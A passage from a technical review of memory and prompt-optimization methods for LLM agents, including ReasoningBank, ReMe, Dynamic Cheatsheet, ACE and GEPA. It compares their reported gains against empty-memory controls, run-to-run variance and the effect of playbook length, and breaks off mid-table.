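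Results on Mind2Web, a set of recorded tasks on real websites, show that a comparison without an empty-memory control can mislead. On types of website absent from the training data, an earlier agent called MindAct chose the correct step 18.6% of the time. The new agent reached 35.5% with workflows it had learned on the test websites, and 32.6% with workflows picked at random from the training websites. So 14 of the 16.9 points gained remained when the workflows came from other kinds of site. General habits of web navigation may carry over, but the new agent also used a different prompt format, which may have helped by itself. The gain in correct steps led to hardly any more finished tasks. MindAct finished 1.0% of tasks, while the new agent finished 0.7% with random workflows and 1.7% with its own.

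### The same methods with newer models

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) retested workflows on WebArena, without the map tasks, using three models from 2025. It compared workflows with Synapse, which gives the agent full transcripts of similar past tasks, and with its own system, also called ReasoningBank. That system stores short notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of strategy. A model judges each attempt without seeing the correct answer, then draws notes from both successes and failures. For a new task, the software finds the most similar past tasks and adds their notes to the agent's instructions.

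| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Full transcripts | 42.1% | 47.7% | 42.6% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 44.1% | 47.6% | 40.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8% | 53.9% | 46.3% |

Workflows now changed scores by +3.6, +0.9 and −0.9 points, far below the double-digit gains with GPT-4. Without a memory, the newer models solved two to three times as many tasks as GPT-4 had on the same page format. They probably already knew many of the routines that GPT-4 had needed to write down, although the two teams' set-ups also differed in other ways.

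ReasoningBank's notes added between 4.6 and 8.3 points. They also beat full transcripts by 3.7 to 6.7 points, so having a record of earlier tasks in the prompt does not explain the whole gain. The agent needed about one fewer step per task. As in the earlier WebArena test, it learned while working through the benchmark, so part of the gain may again come from tasks that share a template.

*Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) gives results for all three older note systems with one model, GPT-4.1-mini. The benchmarks were ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, where the agent carries out simple science experiments in a text world, and PlanCraft, where it makes Minecraft items from a given inventory. ExpeL could give the agent up to 20 rules, two past experiences and three recent reflections. Agent Workflow Memory gave it one workflow. Reflexion kept up to three notes and, unlike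 the other agents, had one retry per task.

| Agent | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | PlanCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory (ReAct) | 29.9% | 20.8% | 41.0% |
| Reflexion, with one retry | 30.6% | 32.2% | 47.0% |
| ExpeL | 60.1% | 30.2% | 36.8% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 37.3% | 33.6% | 29.9% |

ExpeL doubled the success rate on ALFWorld in this experiment, a larger gain than in the original study. But the agents here had no examples of the game in their instructions, so the retrieved experiences were the first demonstrations the model received. The comparison agent in the original study started with two examples.

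On PlanCraft, the two systems that carry notes from one task to the next did worse than no memory. With workflows, success on medium-difficulty tasks fell from 40% to 5%. A likely reason is that each item has its own recipe, so a routine that worked for one can be wrong for the next. Some tasks are also impossible, and the agent has to say so. A record of successful crafting could easily lead it to attempt them anyway.

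### How many notes to retrieve, and which to keep

In *Remember Me, Refine Me*, Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied how many notes the agent reads and how it collects them. Their system, ReMe, attempts each training task eight times and compares the best and worst attempts. The model writes notes that state when to use them and what to do, and another model call rejects notes that are vague or wrong. For a new task, the software retrieves the five notes whose stated use fits best. The model can then rank them by relevance and rewrite them as guidance for the task.

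The two notes printed as examples are 64 and 75 words long. If they are typical, five notes come to about 400 to 500 tokens before rewriting. One is advice to look up a stock's current price before placing a buy order when the user hasn't named a price. Without this note, the agent had made up a price.

Cao and colleagues tested ReMe on AppWorld and on BFCL-V3, a benchmark where the agent must call the right software functions over several conversation turns. They used three sizes of the open model Qwen3, the largest with 32 billion weights. In ReMe's fixed version, the notes come only from training tasks, while in the dynamic version the agent also adds and deletes notes during the test. Scores are averaged over four attempts per task.

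| Benchmark and model | No memory | Fixed notes | Dynamic notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-V3, 8B | 40.3% | 44.5% | 45.2% |
| BFCL-V3, 14B | 48.7% | 51.9% | 55.0% |
| BFCL-V3, 32B | 54.6% | 56.1% | 56.2% |
| AppWorld, 8B | 15.0% | 17.1% | 24.7% |
| AppWorld, 14B | 22.6% | 25.4% | 34.3% |
| AppWorld, 32B | 27.2% | 31.5% | 42.0% |

The fixed version better isolates what a small memory adds on new tasks, and it gained 1.5 to 4.3 points. The dynamic version gained up to 14.8 points on AppWorld, but AppWorld builds three tasks from each scenario. An agent that learns during the test can carry a note from one variant to the next, which may explain why the dynamic version's extra gain over the fixed one is much larger there than on BFCL-V3. The dynamic agent also uses information about which test tasks it has solved, and it retries failed tasks up to three times to find a lesson worth keeping.

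Using the fixed notes, Cao and colleagues varied the number retrieved from zero to ten. Success rose at first, then levelled off, and adding still more notes could lower it. They attribute the decline mainly to the greater chance of including a misleading note, and they chose five notes for their main experiments. These results concern only the number of notes retrieved, and the library they come from can be much larger.

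Some of ReMe's gain comes from extra model calls that reorder and rewrite the retrieved notes before the agent reads them. In a separate test on BFCL-V3, the 8B model, without its usual written reasoning, scored 24.4% with no memory, 27.2% with the notes as retrieved, and 29.0% with the notes reordered and rewritten. The notes as retrieved account for 2.8 of the 4.6 points gained.

As with ExpeL, notes from a stronger model helped more. The 8B model scored 40.3% on BFCL-V3 without memory, 44.5% with its own notes, and 47.8% with notes from the 32B model. The 8B model's own notes helped less when they summarized whole attempts instead of single decisions, raising its score only to 43.0%.

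What the agent stored mattered about as much as having a memory at all. In one run on BFCL-V3, the 8B agent added notes from every attempt during the test, successful or not. It scored 40.8%, barely above the 40.3% with no memory and well below the 44.5% with the original notes alone. When it added notes only from successful attempts, it scored 44.3%. Cao and colleagues think that a single failed attempt often gives too little information to show what went wrong, so the agent draws the wrong lesson. During training, it could compare several attempts at the same task.

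With a well-chosen set of notes, the agent had few new failures. Cao and colleagues found that the 8B model failed 62 of the 150 BFCL-V3 test tasks without ReMe and 47 with it. ReMe's notes helped the model solve 17 tasks that it had failed before, while it failed only two that it had previously solved.

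## How much of the Dynamic Cheatsheet's gain comes from its memory?

The memory accounts for anywhere from none to all of the gain, depending on the model and the test. Suzgun and colleagues ran an empty-memory control on all eight of their main tests, which separates the effect of the notes from that of the longer instructions that come with them. But in the abstract of the version published in March 2026, they still quote gains over a plain prompt, which combine the two effects.

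### Two ways of updating the cheatsheet

Dynamic Cheatsheet works through a test one question at a time. In the basic version, which the paper calls cumulative, the model answers each question with the current memory in its prompt, then acts as curator and rewrites the memory. As curator, it is told to keep what looks correct and reusable, fix or delete entries that a better method has replaced, and keep the memory compact. It doesn't see the correct answer, so a convincing but wrong solution can end up in the memory.

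This order has two drawbacks. The update comes too late to help with the question that prompted it, and past answers are lost unless the curator wrote them down. The second version therefore adds a search and updates the memory before answering. For question $x_i$, memory $M_i$ and answer $\tilde{y}_i$, its steps are:

$$R_i = \mathrm{Retr}(x_i, \{(x_j, \tilde{y}_j)\}_{j<i}, 3)$$

$$M_i = \mathrm{Cur}(M_{i-1}, x_i, R_i)$$

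$$\tilde{y}_i = \mathrm{Gen}(x_i, M_i)$$

The software uses embeddings to find the three earlier questions most similar to the new one, and passes them to the curator with the model's own answers, right or wrong. The curator uses these examples and the new question to rewrite the memory before the model answers. Suzgun and colleagues also tried five and seven examples and saw no significant gain.

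In the retrieval version, the curator reads the question before the model answers it, so the curator could start solving the problem in the memory. The empty-memory control has no such step. Some of the retrieval version's gain may therefore come from processing the question twice, and the experiments cannot show how much.

### Instructions against memory

The plain prompt is an instruction to answer the question in a specified format. All the other versions use a much longer prompt, with instructions to plan, explain each step, check calculations and, where useful, write Python code for the software to run. The control uses this longer prompt with an empty cheatsheet. In the "copied cases" version, the software pastes the three most similar past questions and their answers into the prompt unedited.

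The tests include three sets of AIME questions and the Game of 24. The equation task asks for the missing operators in lines such as 1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro of professional-level multiple-choice questions. These are the scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in percent:

| Test (questions) | Plain prompt | Empty memory | Copied cases | Cumulative | With retrieval |
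|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 23.3 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 6.7 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| AIME 2020–24 (133) | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| Game of 24 (100) | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Equations (250) | 44.8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 100 | 97.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (198) | 59.6 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| MMLU-Pro engineering (250) | 61.2 | 57.2 | 65.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
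| MMLU-Pro physics (250) | 74.0 | 75.6 | 80.4 | 77.6 | 82.0 |

On AIME 2024, Claude solved 7 of the 30 questions with the plain prompt, 11 with the longer instructions and 15 with the cumulative cheatsheet, so the instructions and the memory each added four. On AIME 2025, the instructions added five and the memory added four.

On the larger AIME set, Claude's score rose from 6.7% to 40.6%. It reached 30.1% with nothing in the memory, so 69% of the gain came from the instructions and the use of code. Memory added 14 correct answers out of 133 questions. The starting score is oddly low, given that Claude solved 23.3% of the 2024 questions with the same plain prompt.

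The memory's gain is sometimes larger when measured against the control than against the plain prompt. On the engineering questions, the control's longer instructions lowered Claude's score by 4 points, so the retrieval version scored 10.4 points above the control but 6.4 above the plain prompt. On GPQA-Diamond, the instructions made almost no difference. The retrieval version added 8.6 points there, and the cumulative version added only 1. The retrieval version's gain is better evidence for memory than the AIME results, because no single program or formula solves a set of mixed science questions.

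GPT-4o's results are more uneven:

| Test | Plain prompt | Empty memory | Copied cases | Cumulative | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2020–24 | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 20.3 | 24.8 |
| Game of 24 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Equations | 50.0 | 88.0 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 57.1 | 57.1 | 55.1 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
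| MMLU-Pro engineering | 53.2 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 44.0 | 51.2 |
| MMLU-Pro physics | 75.6 | 70.8 | 75.6 | 70.4 | 75.2 |

In the Game of 24, memory accounts for 80 of the 89 points gained, because the cheatsheet stored the solver described earlier. A short program can also solve the equation task, but there the instructions alone took GPT-4o from 50% to 88%, and the memory added another 12 points. For Claude, memory contributed 43.6 of the 55.2 points gained on that task. GPT-4o probably wrote code for most equations as soon as the prompt suggested it, while Claude did so reliably only once the cheatsheet contained a working program.

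With Dynamic Cheatsheet, GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 doubled from 20% to 40%, but memory accounted for only one of the additional correct answers. On the 133-question set, memory also added one correct answer, but the cumulative version solved five fewer questions than the control.

Claude's failure on the Game of 24 is harder to interpret. Suzgun and colleagues attribute it to limits in the model's innate capacity to find and record a reusable strategy. But Claude solved every equation with the cumulative cheatsheet by storing a reusable routine, so it has that capacity on some tasks. The paper gives only one score per setting, so Claude may have missed the idea by chance in that run.

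GPT-4o did worse with a cheatsheet on both sets of MMLU-Pro questions. In engineering, the cumulative version scored 7.6 points below the control, and either the memory or chance caused that loss of 19 questions. In physics, the score fell by about 5 points, but nearly all of that drop also occurred with an empty memory. Suzgun and colleagues describe the decreases as slight and suspect that the notes are less reliable where the model's knowledge has gaps. The retrieval version scored close to the plain prompt in both subjects.

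The headline figures also use whichever version did better on each test. The 50.0% on AIME 2024 comes from the cumulative version, and the 40.6% on AIME 2020–24 comes from the retrieval version. Anyone using the method has to pick one version in advance. If the retrieval version is used throughout, memory helps Claude answer three more questions correctly on AIME 2024 and two more on AIME 2025.

### Full history, copied cases and voting

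Suzgun and colleagues tested whether having past work in view is enough to produce the gain. On the two 30-question AIME sets, they put all earlier questions and answers into the prompt, along with the longer instructions. Claude scored 26.7% and 6.7%, compared with 36.7% and 23.3% with the longer instructions alone. That is three fewer correct answers on the first exam and five fewer on the second. GPT-4o lost seven and two. Claude's plain-prompt scores were 23.3% and 6.7%, but that prompt lacked the longer instructions, so comparing against it doesn't isolate the effect of the history. At least with these models, the full history lowered scores even though a condensed version of the same experience raised them.

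Three well-chosen cases often did much better than the full record. Claude scored 39.1% on AIME 2020–24 with copied cases, two questions short of the best cheatsheet, so most of the memory's gain there required no distilling. Copied cases produced about three-quarters of the memory's gain on the engineering and physics questions and 3.5 of its 8.6 points on GPQA-Diamond. They produced no gain on AIME 2025.

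In the Game of 24, GPT-4o scored 6% with copied attempts in its memory, compared with 19% with no memory. Most of the copied attempts were presumably failures. One good program helped far more than a set of similar puzzles, but something had to select that program and keep it.

The third comparison was majority voting, in which Claude answered each AIME question three times and the most common answer counted. With the plain prompt, voting left the scores unchanged at 23.3% on AIME 2024 and 6.7% on AIME 2025. With the longer instructions, Claude scored 33.3% on AIME 2024, one question fewer than without voting, and the same 23.3% on AIME 2025. Extra attempts alone therefore don't explain the cheatsheet's gain. However, voting is a weak use of extra computation on hard questions, because it helps only when the right answer is the most frequent one. This comparison also doesn't test how Claude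 would have done with longer reasoning on a single attempt.

### How long the cheatsheets were

The paper gives no token count for the cheatsheets themselves. The nearest thing is a footnote with Claude's average token use on AIME 2024:

| Version | Average tokens |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 370 |
| Empty memory | 494 |
| With retrieval | 1,035 |
| Cumulative | 1,831 |

The figures most likely count text that the model wrote, although the footnote doesn't specify which tokens are counted. They can't include the whole input, because the control's instructions alone run to more than 350 words and would exceed 494 tokens with an exam question added.

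If the count includes the curator's output, the extra text over the control is mainly the rewritten memory. In that case, assuming the answers stayed the same length, the cumulative cheatsheet would have averaged about 1,300 tokens over the exam and the retrieval version's about 540. If the count covers only the answers, it can't be used to estimate the memory's length. Claude would then have written 3.7 times as much per question with the cumulative cheatsheet as without one, and some of the four extra correct answers could be due to longer reasoning.

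Suzgun and colleagues attach the footnote to a statement that the method saves tokens over time by avoiding repeated work. On AIME 2024, however, the cumulative version used almost five times as many tokens on average as the plain prompt. A saving is more plausible in the Game of 24, where a stored program replaces pages of arithmetic.

Memories of this kind can grow much longer, as the 18,282-token one in Zhang and colleagues' example did.

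### One run on thirty questions

Four questions out of 30 is a small difference. A rough standard error for the difference between two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ questions, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For Claude on AIME 2024, with rates of 0.367 and 0.5, the formula gives an error of 12.7 points, about the same as the 13.3 points that memory added. The error is 5.8 points against a gain of 10.5 on AIME 2020–24, and 4.8 against 8.6 on GPQA-Diamond. The formula somewhat overstates the error, because both versions answered the same questions, some of which are easy or impossible for both. Even so, the two 30-question exams alone can't establish an effect of this size.

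Such scores also vary widely between repeated runs of other models. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Scores on small mathematics tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports that a larger open model's scores on AIME 2025 ranged from 30% to 70%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores may well vary less than those of these models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

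A memory experiment can show a gain that disappears on the next batch of tasks. In *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a coding agent with a reminder of its last finding solved four more of the first 48 tasks than the same agent without the reminder. On 50 new tasks, the agent with the reminder solved 18 and the agent without it solved 23. In one comparison, two runs of the agent without memory differed by 6.3 points.

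The best evidence that the gains in Dynamic Cheatsheet aren't pure luck is that Claude beat the control on all eight tests, both with the cumulative version and with retrieval. If memory made no difference and the tests were independent, eight gains out of eight would happen once in 256 tries. The AIME sets may overlap, which would make that result less unlikely, but memory probably helped Claude at least a little on most of these tests. GPT-4o's results are less consistent, with large gains on some tests and ties or losses on others.

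### Similar questions

Suzgun and colleagues say the method works best when the questions share a structure. They suggest that presenting related questions early, or simple ones first, might increase the gain.

The Game of 24 is the extreme case because all 100 puzzles have the same form. GPT-4o scored 99% by finding one program and reusing it about a hundred times. The usual margin of error for 100 questions therefore means little, since the score depends mostly on how soon the model finds the program. The average would be even higher over a thousand such puzzles, but the memory would not help a user who had only one puzzle of each kind.

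In *Dynamic Ledger*, a Stanford student project, Gu, Liu and Yen-Ko tested what happens when the memory also holds strategies for other problems. They gave GPT-4o one correct strategy for each AIME question, drawn from the worked solution. GPT-4o solved 22.5% of the questions with that strategy alone, 19.2% when they mixed in 10 strategies from unrelated problems, and 15.8% with 50, so unrelated entries evidently do some harm. Even with only the right strategy, GPT-4o failed on more than three-quarters of the questions, which fits the tiny contribution of memory to its AIME scores.

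Gu and colleagues also tested both versions of the cheatsheet on 100 problems about mathematical inequalities, which the original study did not use. GPT-4o scored 48% with the plain prompt and 47% with either version of the cheatsheet. On a test of recognizing sensitive information, GPT-5 scored 87% with the plain prompt, 84% with the cumulative version and 87% with the retrieval version. Their own system, which stores strategies as separate entries and fetches only a few, scored 58% on the inequalities and 91% on sensitive information, so the cheatsheet may have failed to improve on the plain prompt because of how it organizes its notes.

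The students' AIME scores for the older methods support the original study less than they seem to. Four of the five match the published scores to the decimal, which suggests that the students rescored outputs that Suzgun and colleagues had released instead of generating new ones.

Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, provide a more independent test, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gave the memory systems feedback on whether each answer was correct, which should have made it easier to keep bad notes out. Scores are in percent:

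| Test | Plain model | Cumulative | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17 | 17 | 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 13 | 23 | 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55 | 57 | 62 |
| MMLU-Pro economics | 84 | 79 | 79 |
| MMLU-Pro engineering | 63 | 52 | 52 |
| MMLU-Pro philosophy | 78 | 65 | 60 |

The gain on GPQA-Diamond with retrieval is close to the original one. On AIME the cheatsheets added between zero and three correct answers, and on MMLU-Pro they lowered scores considerably, including in engineering, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had improved. Averaged over all the tests, including one on using software tools, both versions scored 52% and the plain model 54%. There was no empty-memory control, so the results don't show how much of the loss came from the notes and how much from the instructions around them.

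Wei and colleagues also tried a simpler memory that retrieves similar past questions, with the model's answers and the feedback, without rewriting them. It scored 70% on GPQA-Diamond, 67% in engineering and 59% on average, ahead of both cheatsheets on all three. When a system knows which of its past answers were right, copying the relevant ones may work better than asking the model to summarize them.

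## Do long playbooks beat short prompts?

Long playbooks beat short prompts in most direct comparisons. ACE's playbooks, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens, usually score higher than GEPA's prompts, which typically have one or two thousand. But on the one task where two groups varied the length of an ACE playbook, scores stopped improving beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. The short prompts did better on several other tasks.

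### The argument for length

Zhang and colleagues argue that people often learn best from concise summaries, but language models do better with long, detailed text because they can pick out the relevant parts themselves. They describe two ways other methods lose detail. Brevity bias is the tendency of prompt optimizers to settle on short, generic instructions, such as the near-identical sentences about unit tests quoted earlier. Context collapse is a sudden loss of content when a model rewrites its whole memory.

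Their example of collapse is the rewrite mentioned earlier, from a run of Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. The agent scored 66.7 with the 18,282-token memory, 57.1 with the 122 tokens left after the rewrite, and 63.7 with no memory.

The long memory was therefore only 3 points better than no memory. On AppWorld's normal test set of 168 tasks, the scores would correspond to 112 tasks solved with the long memory, 107 with no memory and 96 with the 122-token memory. Over 18,000 tokens of notes would then have helped with five extra tasks, a difference small enough to be chance. The example does show that a careless rewrite can ruin a memory. But it is weak evidence about well-written short memories, because the 122 tokens were left over from a failed rewrite and the agent did worse with them than with no notes.

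### How ACE builds a playbook

ACE avoids full rewrites by splitting the work into three roles. In the main experiments, one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, plays all of them.

1. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt and marks which lessons helped or misled it.
2. The Reflector reads the transcript, along with the correct answer if there is one, and works out what went right or wrong. It can revise this analysis up to five times.
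3. The Curator turns the analysis into a few new lessons, and ordinary code adds them to the list.

The software also looks for duplicate lessons by comparing their embeddings. It can do this after every addition or only when the playbook outgrows the context window. The agent goes through the training tasks up to five times, so it can add to the playbook when it repeats a task.

Adding lessons one by one mattered more than any other part of the design that Zhang and colleagues tested. On AppWorld's normal test set, the agent averaged 53.3 without a memory and 70.3 with ACE. When the model rewrote the playbook each time, the average was 56.9, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 17. This is good evidence for careful editing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length because they don't report how long the two playbooks were.

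The Reflector and the repeated passes contributed less. With both removed, the average score across the two AppWorld test sets was 55.1, compared with 59.4 for the full system and 42.4 for no memory.

### Results on AppWorld

AppWorld has a normal and a harder "challenge" test set, and each gives two scores. One is the share of tasks completed. The other is the share of scenarios in which the agent completes every variant of the task. These are the results for playbooks and prompts built on the training tasks:

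| Method | Normal, tasks | Normal, scenarios | Challenge, tasks | Challenge, scenarios | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 63.7 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 21.6 | 42.4 |
| Worked examples | 64.3 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 27.3 | 46.0 |
| GEPA | 64.9 | 44.6 | 46.0 | 30.2 | 46.4 |
| ACE | 76.2 | 64.3 | 57.3 | 39.6 | 59.4 |
| ACE without correct answers | 75.0 | 64.3 | 54.4 | 35.2 | 57.2 |

ACE gained 17 points on average and GEPA gained 4. The average counts the same attempts twice, by task and by scenario, and the scenario scores rose more. On task scores alone, ACE gained 12.5 points on the normal set and 15.8 on the challenge set, while GEPA gained 1.2 and 4.5. ACE's lead is still large by this measure, and it solved 19 more tasks than GEPA on the normal set.

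Length alone doesn't explain that lead. For the "worked examples" row, Zhang and colleagues put every training example into the prompt, or as many as the context window could hold. That was probably the longest prompt in the comparison, yet it scored about the same as GEPA's. ACE's distilled lessons improved the score far more than a larger amount of raw examples did. However, the comparison didn't include ACE with an empty playbook, so some of the gain may come from ACE's own instructions.

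ACE's reported lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet is somewhat inflated. Zhang and colleagues compare the cheatsheet's online-learning score of 51.9 with ACE's 59.5, but ACE relied on a playbook built beforehand to reach that score. When ACE starts with an empty playbook, its lead shrinks from 7.6 points to 4.2.

### Specialist knowledge and unreliable feedback

ACE's advantage was also large on some tasks that need specialist knowledge. FiNER asks the model to label items in financial reports with one of 139 types, and Formula asks for financial calculations. DDXPlus is a test of medical diagnosis, and BIRD-SQL asks for database queries. Scores are in percent, again with DeepSeek-V3.1:

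| Test | No memory | GEPA | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiNER | 70.7 | 73.5 | 78.3 |
| Formula | 67.5 | 71.5 | 85.5 |
| DDXPlus | 75.2 | 76.4 | 90.2 |
| BIRD-SQL | 47.8 | 52.2 | 52.9 |

On BIRD-SQL the two methods were nearly equal, and GEPA did better on the moderate and challenging questions.

On the finance tests, ACE had the correct answers to the training questions. Without them, its gain on FiNER fell from 7.6 points to 0.4, but it kept most of its gain on Formula, scoring 83.0 offline. In online learning without correct answers, ACE scored 67.3 on FiNER, 3.4 points below the model with no memory. Dynamic Cheatsheet also scored below that model, by 2.4 points on FiNER and 5 on Formula. A wrong label in a financial report produces no error message, so the model can easily record a mistake as a lesson. Faulty code in AppWorld often fails visibly, which explains why ACE lost only about 2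 points there without correct answers.

A playbook can still work well with some bad lessons if most are sound. Zhang and colleagues instructed the Reflector to write harmful lessons at regular intervals. The FiNER score fell to 66.7 when it did so at every step, but only to 76.1, about 2 points below the normal result, when it did so at every fifth step.

### What the extra tokens cost

On AppWorld, an ACE playbook added an estimated 13,600 tokens or so to each model call, as noted earlier, which more than doubled the agent's input. With GEPA's prompt, the input was 10,918 tokens per call, slightly less than the 11,298 with no memory. An agent makes about 15 calls per task, so ACE raised the input per task from about 172,000 tokens to 366,000.

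These figures come from a reduced version of ACE that made one pass through the training tasks with one round of reflection. The playbook that scored 59.4 took up to five passes and may have been longer. Similar one-pass versions averaged between 55.1 and 56.8, so the first pass probably produced most of the gain.

The same caution applies to the number of tokens needed to build the playbook. Zhang and colleagues report that ACE used 39 million input tokens and GEPA used 204 million, mostly to test candidate prompts on validation tasks. Five passes of ACE at the same rate would use about 196 million, nearly as many as GEPA. ACE also used fewer tokens in *EnterpriseBench* (2026), a test of business decisions, at about 21,400 per question including learning, compared with 48,900 for GEPA. Neither was more accurate on the 50 questions than a method that used fewer tokens.

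### How GEPA evolves a short prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, make the case for brevity. GEPA keeps a pool of candidate prompts and improves them by trial and error:

1. The software picks a prompt from the pool, and the agent tries three training tasks with it.
2. A model reads the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages, and writes a new version of the prompt.
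3. The agent repeats the three tasks with the new version. If the score doesn't improve, the software discards it.
4. If the score improves, the software tests the new prompt on a validation set and adds it to the pool.

The "Pareto" in GEPA's full name, Genetic-Pareto, refers to how it picks which prompt to rewrite next. It finds the prompts with the highest score on each validation task, drops any that another prompt makes redundant, and chooses at random among the rest, favoring those that lead on many tasks. A prompt that handles a few unusual tasks well can therefore survive even if its average score is mediocre. On four benchmarks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, this method raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3. Always rewriting the prompt with the best average raised it to only 54.9.

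GEPA's prompts are short even though the rewriting model is told to include all "niche and domain specific factual information" about the task. A likely reason is that the model must restate everything it keeps in each new version. The models in the study also had a context window of only 16,384 tokens, so a 13,600-token playbook would have left little room for the task.

In one documented sequence of prompts, a short first rewrite accounted for about 70% of the total improvement. The prompts were for PUPA, a benchmark in which a model rewrites a user's request so that an outside model can help without seeing private details. The starting prompt was two sentences long and scored 82.3. The first rewrite, a few hundred words of rules and strategies, scored 91.0. The next two were longer and scored 94.4 and 94.7.

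Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA's prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, an optimizer that combines instructions with worked examples. They also observe that better optimizers tend to write shorter prompts. But most of the text in MIPROv2's prompts consists of examples, so the comparison is evidence for instructions over examples and doesn't test short instructions against long ones.

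### A short prompt against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training adjusts its weights to favor the better ones. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark, and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. Scores are for Qwen3 8B:

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
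| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

More than 90% of GEPA's net lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the model has to search Wikipedia in several steps and a written search strategy can help with every question. GRPO did better on AIME, where each problem needs different reasoning. In most of these runs, GRPO trained only a small set of added weights, though full training on a version of HoVer left a similar gap. The experiment shows that a short text can beat a particular training setup on a small model, but not that prompts beat training in general.

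The prompts written for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts written for GPT-4.1 mini itself.

Zhang and colleagues concede that tasks like HotpotQA often benefit more from concise, high-level instructions than from long contexts, which is consistent with GEPA's large gain on HotpotQA. They add that the Game of 24 may need only one reusable rule. They expect long playbooks to help most when a task requires detailed knowledge of a field, a tool or an environment.

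### Tests by other groups

In *Reflective Context Learning*, Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026) reran both methods with newer models. The agents used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Nano, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the lessons for ACE. Besides AppWorld, they tested on BrowseComp+, a web research benchmark, and RewardBench2, in which the model picks the better response. They compared both methods with a short hand-written starting playbook.

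| Test and model | Start | GEPA | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld normal, Flash Lite | 78.0 | 82.7 | 83.3 |
| AppWorld normal, Nano | 81.5 | 76.2 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld challenge, Flash Lite | 64.3 | 62.6 | 69.1 |
| AppWorld challenge, Nano | 75.8 | 66.7 | 80.7 |
| BrowseComp+, Flash Lite | 28.9 | 35.3 | 37.3 |
| BrowseComp+, Nano | 40.7 | 48.7 | 50.0 |
| RewardBench2, Flash Lite | 75.9 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
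| RewardBench2, Nano | 67.2 | 76.5 | 62.7 |

ACE did better in six of the eight comparisons and tied in one. Its gains on AppWorld were about 5 points, much smaller than the 12 to 16 with DeepSeek-V3.1, but the newer models already solved most of the tasks. On RewardBench2, GPT-5.4 Nano did worse with ACE than with the starting playbook. Vassilyev and colleagues suggest that step-by-step rules interfered because the task calls for a single judgement.

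These results are weak evidence about length. This simplified ACE made at most 30 updates, each based on one failed attempt, and could delete or revise old lessons, so its playbooks were probably much shorter than those in the original study. ACE's advantage here may come more from keeping lessons separate and editable than from the amount of text.

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on five tasks. Qwen3 8B answered the questions in the safety test, and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered those in the other four.

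| Test | No memory | GEPA | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiNER | 58% | 66% | 71% |
| Ingredients of a chemical reaction | 6% | 15% | 18% |
| Disease from symptoms | 63.7% | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| Criminal charge (F1) | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Unsafe requests (F1) | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. ACE scored higher than GEPA on the first three tests and lower on the other two. On the symptom test, copying worked examples into the prompt reached 84.4%, better than either method. Ye and colleagues think the small model in the safety test performed better with a concise prompt.

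### Comparing texts of the same length

ACE and GEPA differ in how they learn as well as in how much they write, so the comparisons so far don't isolate the effect of length. Ye and colleagues also measured accuracy on FiNER at several lengths, including for their own method, MCE. In MCE, an agent studies a large batch of attempts and then reorganizes its whole memory, which is stored as files and code.

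| Memory | Tokens | FiNER accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58% |
| GEPA | typically 1,000–2,000 | 66% |
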